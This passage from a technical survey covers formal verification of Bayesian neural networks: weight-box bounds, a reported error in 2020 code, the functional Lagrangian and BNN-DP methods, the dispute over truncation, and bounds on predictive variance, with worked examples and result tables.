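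$$p_c^L(J_i) = \frac{e^{y_c^L}}{e^{y_c^L} + \sum_{k \neq c} e^{y_k^U}}$$

The highest possible probability, $p_c^U(J_i)$, comes from the opposite choice. Let $m = \sum_i P(J_i)$ be the covered mass, the total mass of boxes that do not overlap. Then for every $x$ in the region,

$$\sum_i P(J_i)\,p_c^L(J_i) \;\leq\; \bar p_c(x) \;\leq\; \sum_i P(J_i)\,p_c^U(J_i) + (1 - m).$$

The upper bound includes the term $1 - m$ because the networks outside the boxes could all give class $c$ a probability of 1. The lower bound covers the case where they all give it 0. The gap between the bounds is therefore at least $1 - m$. If the boxes cover 90% of the posterior and class $c$ has a probability between 0.85 and 0.95 in each of them, its averaged probability lies between 0.765 and 0.955, which proves that a system with a threshold of 0.75 never defers. If the same boxes covered only half of the posterior,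 the bounds would be 0.425 and 0.975, which are too far apart to decide whether the system ever defers.

For a stored list of HMC samples, the verifier sets the margin to zero, so each box contains one network, and checking the whole list leaves no mass uncovered. The problem of uncovered mass is worst when a Gaussian posterior is combined with a numerical output. A finite number of bounded boxes always leaves some of the Gaussian's mass uncovered, and if the output has no known limits, the worst case for that mass is infinite. The formula then gives no bound on the mean output.

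### From an upper bound to a certificate of uncertainty

If a system defers when its top averaged class probability is below $t$, an upper bound below $t$ for every class certifies that it defers throughout the region. Such a certificate of uncertainty requires the boxes to cover much of the posterior. With $K$ classes, the covered networks must contribute at least $m/K$ to the upper bound of some class, and the uncovered mass adds $1 - m$. The total can be below $t$ only if

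$$m > \frac{K(1 - t)}{K - 1}.$$

The boxes must hold more than two thirds of the posterior with ten classes and a threshold of 0.4, and more than 90% with two classes and a threshold of 0.55.

### Certificates for clothing and traffic signs

Wicker and colleagues tested both settings in the 2023 preprint. The first test used a BNN with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on handwritten digits with a method that encourages verifiable robustness. They showed it 1,000 images of clothing from FashionMNIST and counted a prediction as uncertain if the top probability was below 0.4. On the unaltered images, the top probability never exceeded about 0.25. They certified that the network stayed uncertain when every pixel could change by up to 0.06, but could guarantee nothing at 0.10. Both results use bounds averaged over all the images, and they do not report how many images could be certified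 individually.

The same network's average lower bound for the correct digit stayed above 0.5 up to a pixel change of 0.075, so the clothing result isn't due to low confidence on every input.

The second test used photographs of two German traffic signs, a 50 km/h limit and a construction warning. The network was convolutional, with 471,000 parameters, and each pixel could change by up to 2/255. A prediction counted as uncertain if the top probability was below 0.55:

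| Images | Number tested | Certified result |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 400 | 398 uncertain |
| Nonsense signs | 10 | 8 uncertain |
| Foreign signs | 10 | 9 uncertain |
| Ordinary test signs | 250 | 53.8% correct |

The certificates for strange images look less impressive given the network's low accuracy on ordinary ones. On a task with only two possible answers, its test accuracy was 72% according to the description of the experiment and 74% according to the discussion of limitations. The 2024 version replaces the experiment, so it doesn't settle which figure is right. A version of the network trained without the robustness method reached 98% accuracy, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify its robustness or uncertainty for any image they tried.

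A network that is rarely confident is easy to certify as uncertain. One that gave both signs a probability of 0.5 on every image would pass every uncertainty test and be useless. The preprint does not report how often the traffic sign network was also certified as uncertain on ordinary signs, so the network may simply be rarely confident. The 53.8% figure does not rule this out. With two classes, images are certified as correct as long as the right class stays above 0.5, so the system could still defer on some of those images.

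The 2024 experiments give better evidence on this point. Wicker and colleagues used three kinds of traffic sign and a network with 96% accuracy, and still obtained some guarantees of both correctness and uncertainty. But these guarantees held only for pixel changes up to about 0.001, roughly an eighth of the earlier 2/255 if the pixel scales are the same. They also tested the uncertainty of a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using images of digits and clothing and a threshold of 0.8. For very small changes, they could certify many more digits than clothing images. They could not certify uncertainty at all at a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels.

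### How much of the posterior do the boxes hold?

Every additional weight multiplies a box's mass by a number below 1. An interval of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean holds 98.76% of a Gaussian. In the 2023 aircraft collision study, each network had 4 inputs, 125 hidden neurons and 5 outputs. Counting the added constants, that makes 1,255 independent weights. A box that extends 2.5 standard deviations from the mean in every direction then holds

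$$0.9876^{1255} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

of the posterior, or about 1.5 parts in ten million. (The preprint's introduction mentions about 5,000 parameters for these networks, which would make the mass far smaller.)

The table gives the mass of one box centred on the posterior mean, the position that captures the most for a given width:

| Network | Weights | ±2.5 s.d. | ±3 s.d. | ±4 s.d. | ±5 s.d. |
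|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 1,255 | $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| Digits, 128 hidden neurons | 101,770 | $10^{-552}$ | $10^{-119}$ | 0.002 | 0.94 |
| Two traffic signs | 471,000 | $10^{-2556}$ | $10^{-553}$ | $10^{-13}$ | 0.76 |

The method instead centres its boxes on random samples, so they must be about 1.4 times as wide to hold the same probability mass on average.

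According to the preprint, the collision study used five boxes per bound with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. Together, five such boxes can contain at most 0.8 millionths of the probability in a Gaussian posterior. By the formulas above, the lower bound on probabilistic robustness could then be at most 0.0000008, and the upper bound at least 0.999999. Yet Wicker and colleagues report lower bounds above 0.98 or upper bounds below 0.05 for most of the regions. They also report a gap of at most about 0.16 between the bounds on the variational networks' averaged prediction, which would require the boxes to cover at least 84% of the posterior.

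The uncertainty certificates have the same problem. For the digit network, the boxes had to cover more than two thirds of the posterior mass, and the stated settings were five boxes of ±2.5 standard deviations. For the traffic sign network, they had to cover more than 90%, with three boxes of ±3 standard deviations. If all the weights had independent Gaussian posteriors, as the preprint describes, these boxes would cover almost none of the mass and the upper bounds would be practically 1.

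Drawing more boxes of the same size is impractical, because covering 90% of the posterior in the collision study would take at least 5.8 million. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that with a fixed margin, the number of samples must grow exponentially with the number of weights. The arithmetic supports this rather than the preprint's estimate that the number must grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons.

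Wider boxes can fix this, and the required width grows slowly. For the digit network, the mass of a centred box rises from 0.2% at 4 standard deviations to 94% at 5. It is therefore plausible that, as Wicker and colleagues report in the 2024 version, a single box with a suitable margin can give a lower bound of 0.8 in the collision task. That would require a margin of about 3.7 standard deviations around the mean, or typically about 5.3 around a random sample. Bound propagation would also have to give useful ranges for a box that large, which is possible if the standard deviations are small.

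### The error in the 2020 code

Batten and colleagues found a mistake in the code published with the 2020 paper. The correct procedure multiplies the probabilities of the individual weights within each box, then adds the results across boxes. The code instead merged each weight's intervals from all the boxes, computed the probability of the merged interval, and then multiplied across the weights.

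A case with two weights shows why the order matters. Suppose there are two safe boxes, and each weight has a probability of 0.4 of lying in the first box's interval and 0.4 of lying in the second's, with no overlap. Each box has mass $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, so together they hold 0.32. The code would compute $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The extra 0.32 is the mass of networks with one weight in the first box's interval and the other in the second's, which the verifier never checked. With thousands of weights, almost all of the reported mass can come from such combinations.

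Batten and colleagues asked two machine learning experts to review this part of the code without telling them it might contain an error, and both found the same problem. Batten and colleagues conclude that the method is correct but the 2020 results are large overestimates, including lower bounds of 0.97 to 0.9999 in an earlier collision avoidance task and a bound above 0.9 for more than half of 100 images of digits.

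Their correction covers the 2020 code but not the code for the later experiments. The same mistake would not be enough to explain the 2023 collision results. Merging five sampled boxes of ±2.5 standard deviations weight by weight would give an average mass of about 9% for 1,255 weights, far below 98%. The experiments may have used wider boxes than the preprint states, or computed the mass differently. The main text of the 2024 version cites Batten and colleagues but does not discuss the error or the earlier settings.

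The formulas are sound, and the 2020 values were too high. It is unclear how the 2023 experiments reached the covered mass that their reported bounds require. Until someone reproduces those experiments and documents how the mass was calculated, the clothing and traffic sign results are weak evidence that the method can certify uncertainty for Gaussian posteriors of this size.

In the preprint, Wicker and colleagues attacked a digit network 100 times, and all the resulting averaged probabilities lay between their bounds. A result outside the bounds would have proved the bounds wrong, but the test doesn't resolve the question, because bounds that ignored the uncovered networks could also pass it. Networks drawn from the same posterior often behave much like those in the boxes.

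### Searching for larger safe boxes

A fixed margin works poorly even when the probability mass is computed correctly. Boxes contain almost no mass if the margin is too small, and they fail the safety check and are not counted if it is too large. The best margin also varies between inputs. Batten and colleagues therefore let each box grow. Their first algorithm, pure iterative expansion, starts with a small box around a sampled weight vector and uses bound propagation to check whether it is safe. If it is, the algorithm widens the box to two times its original width, then three times, and so on until a check fails. It keeps the last box that passed.

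The second algorithm, gradient-guided iterative expansion, also uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The gradient shows whether increasing a given weight moves the output towards the unsafe set or away from it, and the algorithm extends the interval further in the direction that leads away. If the gradient is zero, as it is for weights that feed an inactive ReLU neuron, the algorithm extends the interval further in both directions. Because the gradient is local, it can be misleading for large weight changes, but the method remains sound because bound propagation still checks every box.

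Batten and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network of two weights, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x))$, where the input is fixed at $x = 1$ and outputs up to 1 are safe. Both weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that the sampled weights are both 0.5:

| Box | Interval for each weight | Largest output | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 0.25 | [0.25, 0.75] | 0.56 | 0.03 |
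| Fixed margin of 0.75 | [−0.25, 1.25] | 1.56 (unsafe) | 0 |
| Uniform expansion in steps of 0.25 | [0, 1] | 1 | 0.12 |
| Gradient-guided, with twice the step downwards | [−0.5, 1] | 1 | 0.28 |

Lowering either weight reduces the output here, so the guided search can extend the box downwards without making it unsafe.

For the main comparison, Batten and colleagues corrected the 2020 code, tuned its margin by a grid search, and gave all three methods the same number of bound propagation runs per image. These are some of the average lower bounds on probabilistic robustness, in per cent:

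| Network | Largest pixel change | Fixed boxes | Uniform expansion | Gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Digits, 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 512 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

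The abstract reports an improvement of up to 40%. In the full results, the largest gain is 32.4 percentage points, for the single layer of 128 neurons, and the largest ratio is 3.7, for the single layer of 512. The guided search was never worse than the other two methods, but none of the three could prove anything for the largest digit network. The photograph network had fixed weights in its five convolutional layers and uncertain weights only in the last three. Its listed pixel change is zero, so the bound covers only the unaltered image.

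The results behind this average differ greatly between images. For one photograph, uniform expansion gave a bound of 36.5%, and a modest use of the gradient raised it to 97.8%. For most of the networks, the bounds remained below the share of sampled networks that passed an interval check individually, so the search still missed safe weights.

These results also show how corrected bounds can be far from zero for networks with a hundred thousand weights. Batten and colleagues note that the six digit networks from the 2020 paper have very narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of about 0.00001. A box can extend many standard deviations in every direction and still contain only nearly identical networks, so verifying such a posterior is close to verifying a single network. For the layer of 256 neurons, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound either above 99.9% or below 0.1%.

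That is a serious limitation for deferral, because networks with nearly the same weights tend to make similar predictions. A posterior this narrow is easy to cover with boxes but gives little warning about unfamiliar inputs. Batten and colleagues also trained two networks to recognize digits, with standard deviations about a hundred times larger, which are a better test. The guided search gave average bounds of 71.8% for the network with two layers of 50 neurons, shown above. For the network with two layers of 150 neurons, it gave 56.4% at a pixel change of only 0.001.

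The search needs a pass-or-fail check for each box, which probabilistic robustness provides. Bounds on the averaged prediction provide no natural stopping point. Enlarging a box reduces the uncovered mass but widens its range of outputs, so the bound on a class probability may get tighter or looser.

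## Bounding the averaged prediction layer by layer

A weight box specifies an interval for every weight in the network, so its probability mass shrinks quickly as networks grow. Two methods bound the averaged prediction directly, without weight boxes. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) introduced the functional Lagrangian, which links neighbouring layers with penalty functions. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) works backwards from the output to the input.

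Both methods require the weights of different layers to be independent under the posterior, as they are in most variational approximations. A verifier can then fix the output of one layer and average over the next layer's weights without considering the rest of the network.

Let $z_0 = x$ be the input and $z_k$ the output of layer $k$, which is random because the weights are. Let $h(z_K)$ be the quantity to average, computed from the last layer's output, such as the softmax probability of one class. The aim is to bound $\mathbb{E}[h(z_K) \mid x]$ for every $x$ in the input region $X$. An upper bound can certify that a system always defers, and a lower bound, obtained by applying the same method to $-h$, can certify that it never does.

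### Penalty functions between layers

The functional Lagrangian assigns a function $\lambda_k$ to the output of each layer. For any choice of these functions, the averaged prediction on $X$ is at most

$$\max_{x \in X} \mathbb{E}[\lambda_1(z_1) \mid x] \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \max_{z_k} \Bigl( \mathbb{E}[\lambda_{k+1}(z_{k+1}) \mid z_k] - \lambda_k(z_k) \Bigr) \;+\; \max_{z_K} \bigl( h(z_K) - \lambda_K(z_K) \bigr).$$

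The bound is sound for any choice of penalties because each maximum is at least as large as the average of the same expression over the network's random outputs. When the maxima are replaced by these averages, every $\lambda_k$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel and leave exactly $\mathbb{E}[h(z_K) \mid x]$.

If all the penalties are zero, only the last term remains. The bound is then the largest value of $h$ on the range of the final layer, which is what ordinary bound propagation gives. The ideal penalties are

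$$\lambda_K(z) = h(z), \qquad \lambda_k(z) = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_{k+1}(z_{k+1}) \mid z_k = z].$$

With the ideal penalties, every term after the first is zero, and the first is the true maximum of the averaged prediction. Computing these penalties is as hard as solving the original problem, so in practice the verifier picks a simple family of penalty functions and uses gradient descent to search for the one that gives the lowest bound.

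### A small example

Berrada and colleagues illustrate the method with a random input $X_0$ between −1 and 1 with mean 0 and variance 1. The only such variable takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, so $X_0^2$ is always 1. A second variable $X_1$ follows a normal distribution with mean $X_0^2$ and variance 1, truncated to $[0, 1]$. The task is to find an upper bound on the average of $e^{-X_1}$.

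Considering only the range of $X_1$ gives a bound of 1, for the worst case $X_1 = 0$. A linear penalty $\lambda(x) = \theta x$ gives

$$\max_{x \in [0,1]} \bigl(e^{-x} - \theta x\bigr) + \theta\,\mathbb{E}[X_1].$$

With $\theta = e^{-1} - 1 \approx -0.632$, the expression in brackets equals 1 at both ends of the interval and is smaller in between, so its maximum is 1. Berrada and colleagues give the mean of $X_1$ as $X_0^2 = 1$, so the bound is $1 - 0.632 \approx 0.37$.

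The last step contains an error that affects only the illustration, not the theorem. Truncating a normal distribution with mean 1 to $[0, 1]$ removes everything above the mean and lowers the mean to about 0.54. The same penalty then gives $1 - 0.632 \times 0.54 \approx 0.66$. The true average of $e^{-X_1}$ is about 0.61, so 0.37 is too low to be an upper bound, while 0.66 is valid and fairly tight. The ideal penalty, $\lambda(x) = e^{-x}$, gives the true average exactly.

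### Linear penalties in a network

For networks with random weights, Berrada and colleagues used linear penalties, $\lambda_k(z) = \theta_k^\top z$. The average of a linear function of $Wz + b$ depends only on the mean weights, and each middle term splits into separate maxima, one per neuron, each with a closed formula. The last term, which contains the softmax, needs an exact calculation that takes more computation. Approximate maxima are enough during the search, but the final evaluation must be exact or an overestimate.

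The neuron in the earlier interval example has one input $x$ in $[1, 2]$ and one Gaussian weight $w$ with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, followed by a ReLU. If the weight's distribution is cut off at three standard deviations, $w$ lies in $[-2, 4]$ and $y = wx$ lies in $[-4, 8]$, so interval arithmetic bounds the ReLU output by 8. The penalty $\tfrac{2}{3}y$ lowers the bound on the average output to 4, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) - \tfrac{2}{3}y$ is at most $\tfrac{8}{3}$ and the average of $\tfrac{2}{3}y$ is at most $\tfrac{4}{3}$. The true maximum of the average output is about 2.16.

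Each maximum runs over the range of a layer's outputs, which the verifier must first compute by bound propagation. Loose ranges can therefore weaken the final bound. The appendix of *Make Sure You're Unsure* reports a test of whether digit classifiers keep the correct label. For a network with two hidden layers and 256 neurons, the verifier certified 70.0% of images using ranges from linear bounds, but only 36.9% using ranges from interval arithmetic.

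That test used six BNNs from Wicker and colleagues' 2020 work and the first 500 test images for each. With linear bounds for the ranges, the functional Lagrangian always certified more images than bound propagation alone. The improvement was largest for the network with a single layer of 512 neurons, where the certified share rose from 60.2% to 74.6% at a pixel change of 0.025. An attack left 82.8% of that network's labels correct, so the true share lies between 74.6% and 82.8%. For the largest network, with two layers and 1,024 neurons, the certified share rose only from 39.4% to 42.4%, although 74.8% of the labels stayed correct under the attack.

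### Guaranteed detection of unfamiliar images

In the experiment most relevant to deferral, Berrada and colleagues tested whether low confidence can identify out-of-distribution images after an attacker has altered them to raise the confidence. They measured confidence as the highest averaged class probability and scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random in-distribution image gets a higher confidence than a random out-of-distribution one. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 100%, and random ranking gives 50%.

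They report two versions of the AUC. The guaranteed AUC uses the verifier's upper bound on each unfamiliar image's confidence under attack, while the adversarial AUC uses the highest confidence that an actual attack achieved. Suppose three familiar images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. An attack raises two unfamiliar images to 0.62 and 0.75, and the verifier proves upper bounds of 0.65 and 0.85. With the attacked confidences, the familiar image has the higher confidence in four of the six pairs, so the adversarial AUC is 67%. With the upper bounds, it has the higher confidence in three pairs, so the guaranteed AUC is 50%. The AUC under the best possible attack lies between the two.

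The digit networks had to distinguish MNIST digits from images in EMNIST, a related collection that includes handwritten letters. The photograph networks, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, had to detect images from CIFAR-100, which has other classes. All AUC values are in per cent:

| Network | Largest pixel change | Guaranteed, bound propagation | Guaranteed, functional Lagrangian | Adversarial |
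|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, BNN with 2 layers of 128 | 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 |
| | 0.03 | 38.5 | 53.1 | 88.6 |
| | 0.05 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 88.8 |
| Digits, convolutional with dropout | 0.01 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 71.6 |
| | 0.03 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 57.6 |
| | 0.05 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 44.0 |
| Photographs, smallest dropout network | 0.001 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 60.9 |
| Photographs, middle dropout network | 0.001 | 0.0 | 25.8 | 64.7 |
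| Photographs, largest dropout network | 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 |

Only two of the nine guarantees are above 50%. A detector that assigned confidences at random would score 50% against any attacker, so a guarantee of 29.5% is sound but of little practical use. It is still better than the 0% from bound propagation, which could not rule out an attack that gives every unfamiliar image a higher confidence than every familiar one.

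A low guarantee does not mean that the detector is bad. For the largest photograph network, the worst-case AUC could be anywhere from 29.5% to 67.4%. The adversarial figures are also too optimistic for at least the first network. They rise from 86.9% to 88.8% as the limit on the attacker's changes grows from 0.01 to 0.05, even though the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does. If the images were the same each time, the stronger attacks must have missed inputs that the weakest one found, and the worst-case AUC at 0.05 is at most 86.9%.

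The photograph results cover very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so a region of 0.001 contains no other 8-bit image. The dropout networks were also random in only one layer, which in the photograph networks was a layer of 128 neurons near the output. These results therefore provide little evidence about networks with uncertain weights in every layer.

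The framework also covers random noise in the input. In a separate test with fixed network weights, the noise came from an unknown distribution of a known type. Linear penalties raised the guaranteed AUC only from 5.4% to 5.6%, but adding an exponential term to the first penalty raised it to 23.2%. Richer penalties may therefore help with random weights too, if the resulting maximisation problems can be solved.

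### Working backwards from the output

BNN-DP treats the network as a system that evolves over time, with each layer as one time step. It uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem with many steps by starting from the last one. For each layer, a value function $V_k(z)$ gives the average final result if the output of layer $k$ is $z$:

$$V_K(z) = h(z), \qquad V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{W_k}\bigl[V_k(z_k) \mid z_{k-1} = z\bigr].$$

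After the last backward step, $V_0(x)$ is the averaged prediction at input $x$. The ideal penalties satisfy the same equations, so the ideal $\lambda_k$ is $V_k$. The functional Lagrangian approximates $V_k$ with a simple function, and any mismatch enters the bound through the maxima, whereas BNN-DP bounds $V_k$ above and below with one piecewise linear function each.

Suppose that a linear function already bounds $V_k$ from above. To move the bound back through a ReLU layer, the verifier needs the average output of each neuron. For a fixed $z$, the sum that enters the neuron is a weighted combination of Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian too, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Replacing its negative values with zero gives a rectified Gaussian, whose mean is

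$$g(\mu, \sigma) = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $t$, and $\varphi(t)$ is its density at $t$. In the one-weight example, the sum has mean $x$ and standard deviation $x$, so the average output is $g(x, x) \approx 1.083x$, which lies between 1.08 and 2.17 for inputs in $[1, 2]$. This range is exact for the untruncated Gaussian.

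In a real layer, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ both vary with $z$. Adams and colleagues prove that $g$ is a convex function of $z$, meaning it curves upwards, so any tangent plane is a lower bound. For the upper bound, they first bound $\sigma$ by a linear function of $z$, then fit a plane above $g$.

A single linear function cannot bound a curved value function tightly when the neuron outputs have no limits. The method therefore divides the possible outputs of each layer into a central box and the rest, with different linear functions for each. It can split the central box further, but almost all the experiments used only two pieces per hidden layer.

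This resembles the weight boxes, but the box now has one dimension per neuron in a layer instead of one per weight in the network. For fixed $z$, a box extending four standard deviations either side of the mean inputs to 128 neurons holds 99.2% of the probability. For the digit network with one layer of 128 neurons, a weight box of the same width in standard deviations holds about 0.2% of the posterior. BNN-DP also bounds the contribution from outside the central box, so its result covers the whole posterior.

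For classification, the method divides the possible pre-softmax scores into pieces in the same way. It finds the lowest and highest class probability in each piece and weights them by that piece's probability. This is less precise than the functional Lagrangian's exact softmax calculation, but much faster.

Two of the paper's formulas need correction before the method is sound. One bounds a neuron's average contribution from an unbounded piece by $\max(\mu, 0)/2 + \sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, wherever the piece starts. For a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 1 and a piece that starts at 0, the formula gives 1.90, but the true value is 3.00. The formula is correct if the piece starts above the mean. The other formula, which defines the edges of the central box, has the maximum and minimum over $z$ swapped, so the box may not contain the means and can even be empty. Both formulas are easy to fix,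 but the published results are proofs only if the code uses correct versions.

### Results for numerical outputs

Adams and colleagues compared the two methods on networks that predict a number. One dataset was a noisy sine function of two inputs, and the other, Kin8nm, described the motion of a robot arm with eight links. They measured the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the mean output over an input region, averaged over 100 test points. A smaller gap is better. They ran the functional Lagrangian (FL) with the weights cut off at three and at five standard deviations. These are some of the results in *BNN-DP*:

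| Hidden layers | Largest input change | Sine, BNN-DP | Sine, FL (3 s.d.) | Sine, FL (5 s.d.) | Robot arm, BNN-DP | Robot arm, FL (3 s.d.) | Robot arm, FL (5 s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.044 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 of 512 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 0.041 | 6.0 | 12.6 |
| 2 of 128 | 0.001 | 0.239 | 20.1 | 112 | 0.240 | 421 | 1,460 |
| 3 of 64 | 0.0005 | 0.477 | 74.8 | 699 | 0.348 | 59,305 | 12,639 |
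| 3 of 256 | 0.0005 | 14.2 | 2,882 | 275,408 | 69.5 | 21.9 million | 3.4 million |

BNN-DP gave far tighter bounds in every case, with similar run times. For one hidden layer, its gap hardly depended on the number of neurons. But its bounds also became useless for the largest networks, because a gap of 14 is too wide to be informative about a function built from sine waves.

The functional Lagrangian is probably not as weak as its enormous numbers suggest. Cutting the weights off at three standard deviations instead of five can only shrink the ranges over which the method maximises, so the best possible bound cannot get worse. Yet for the robot arm, with three hidden layers of 64 or 256 neurons, the gap was several times larger at three standard deviations than at five. At least in those runs, the search for penalties must have stopped far from the best ones.

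### Results for classification

For classifiers, Adams and colleagues measured the largest pixel change for which each method could prove that the label stays the same, again averaged over 100 images. Here, larger values are better:

| Images and network | BNN-DP | FL (3 s.d.) | FL (5 s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer of 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0102 | 0.0090 |
| Digits, 1 layer of 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0073 | 0.0070 |
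| Digits, 3 layers of 256 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Clothing, 1 layer of 512 | 0.0092 | 0.0048 | 0.0044 |
| Clothing, 3 layers of 256 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |
| Clothing, 1 convolutional layer and 1 layer of 64 | 0.00065 | 0.00122 | 0.00112 |
| Photographs, 2 convolutional layers | 0.00007 | 0.00010 | 0.00009 |
| Photographs, 3 convolutional layers | 0.00011 | 0.00021 | 0.00019 |

BNN-DP did at least as well on every fully connected network, and often certified a change about twice as large. The paper's introduction reports an average improvement of 93% on clothing images, but the full results for the fully connected networks show about 78% over the version with five standard deviations and 62% over the one with three.

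The order reverses for the convolutional networks, which used dropout in the convolutional layers and Gaussian weights in the fully connected ones. Adams and colleagues call the functional Lagrangian's advantage slight, but it certified changes 1.3 to 1.9 times as large as BNN-DP did. They attribute this to the functional Lagrangian leaving out part of the posterior. That explanation is doubtful for the version that cuts the posterior off at five standard deviations, because the fully connected layers have at most about 100,000 weights, and with that many, the cut still keeps at least about 94% of the posterior. BNN-DP's coarser treatment of the softmax may explain more of the difference.

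None of these tests bounded the averaged probability, and verifying a deferral threshold requires that bound. A proof that the label stays the same does not show whether its probability is 0.95 or 0.55.

A later comparison suggests that BNN-DP's bounds on probabilities can be very loose. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied BNN-DP to a digit classifier and bounded the average difference between the probability of the strongest wrong class and that of the correct one. This difference always lies between −1 and 1, so bounds 2 apart would be uninformative, and BNN-DP's were 1.57 apart. The paper's own method gave bounds 0.1 or 0.2 apart, but it samples the inputs as well as the weights. Its guarantee holds with a stated confidence and covers average behaviour over random inputs, not every input that an attacker could choose.

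### The dispute over truncation

Berrada and colleagues truncate each weight's Gaussian at three standard deviations because the functional Lagrangian needs finite ranges. Adams and colleagues object that the resulting bounds are not guaranteed for the original BNN. For example, they say that the method verifies only 0.1% of the posterior for a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons.

The figure is correct. With one input and one output, such a network has 2,497 weights, counting the added constants. Each lies within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973, so all of them do with probability

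$$0.9973^{2497} \approx 0.0012.$$

The truncated distribution keeps a far smaller share of the original posterior for the digit BNN in the detection experiment. Berrada and colleagues list this network with 2,000 parameters, but two hidden layers of 128 neurons require about 118,000 for images of 784 pixels. With 118,000 parameters, the share is about $10^{-139}$.

The guarantee holds exactly for the truncated network. Berrada and colleagues define their BNN as one with a truncated Gaussian posterior, and they list the need for bounded distributions as a limitation. Any variational posterior is already an approximation chosen by the designer, who can choose a truncated one. The deployed system must then sample from that truncated posterior too, so it needs only to redraw any weight that falls outside its interval.

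These small percentages also overstate the difference between the two distributions. A typical draw for the network with 48 neurons per layer has about seven of its 2,497 weights outside the limits, which excludes the whole network, yet truncation reduces each weight's standard deviation by only 1.3%. The averaged predictions are therefore probably close, but the method does not prove it. If the deployed system draws from the full Gaussian, a certificate for the truncated one covers only 0.1% of the networks drawn and does not constrain the other 99.9%.

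Truncating further out removes most of this gap. Truncating at five standard deviations keeps 99.9% of the posterior for the network with 48 neurons per layer and 93% for the digit BNN, which rises to 99.98% at six. Adding the missing share to the upper bound, as with weight boxes, then gives a proof for the full posterior. This works only for class probabilities, not for unbounded numerical outputs.

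Wider truncation limits make the functional Lagrangian's bounds looser. In the one-weight example, the best bound from a linear penalty is $1 + t$ with truncation at $t$ standard deviations, so it rises from 4 to 6 as $t$ goes from 3 to 5, while the true maximum stays near 2.17. Adams and colleagues saw the same effect in a network with 2,048 hidden neurons trained on a sine curve. The interval for the mean output was $[-1.68, 0.59]$ with truncation at one standard deviation and $[-7.07, 9.31]$ at three. BNN-DP avoids this trade-off because it averages over the tails of the Gaussian instead of maximising over them.

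The truncation objection does not apply to the dropout networks in the detection experiment. Their random weights take only finitely many values, so the ranges are finite without truncation and the guarantees cover the whole distribution.

### Related work since 2023

Later research has mostly addressed related problems. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) approximates the distribution of a network's outputs by a mixture of simpler distributions, with provable error bounds. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) deals with variational autoencoders, which generate data from random internal variables, and describes the functional Lagrangian as a general framework that covers both them and BNNs. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives an algorithm that is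 sound and, under mild conditions, complete. The algorithm handles random inputs to a network with fixed weights, so applying it to a BNN would mean treating every uncertain weight as another random input.

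## Bounding predictive variance over an input region

Predictive variance is the natural deferral signal for a numerical output, because top probability and entropy are computed over classes. To certify a deferral rule based on variance, a verifier must bound $V(x)$ from below or above for every $x$ in the input region.

No published experiment appears to certify a BNN's predictive variance over an input region. Wicker and colleagues certify uncertainty through class probabilities, and *BNN-DP* tests the averaged prediction. The closest published results are for Gaussian processes. The bounds derived below for ensembles and BNNs therefore come from elementary reasoning rather than reported results, and it is unknown how tight they would be on trained networks.

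### Two averages that move together

Variance is the mean square of the outputs minus the square of their mean:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[f(x,w)^2\bigr] - \bigl(\mathbb{E}_w[f(x,w)]\bigr)^2.$$

A verifier that can bound averages can bound each part separately. If the mean lies in $[a, b]$ throughout the region and the mean square lies in $[c, d]$, then

$$c - \max(a^2, b^2) \;\leq\; V(x) \;\leq\; d - \min_{t \in [a,b]} t^2.$$

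These bounds are sound but often useless. Take two equally weighted networks, $f_1(x) = x$ and $f_2(x) = x + 1$, on the region $[-1, 1]$. Their outputs are always 1 apart, so the variance is 0.25 everywhere. The separate ranges are:

| Quantity | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean square | 0.25, at $x = -0.5$ | 2.5, at $x = 1$ |
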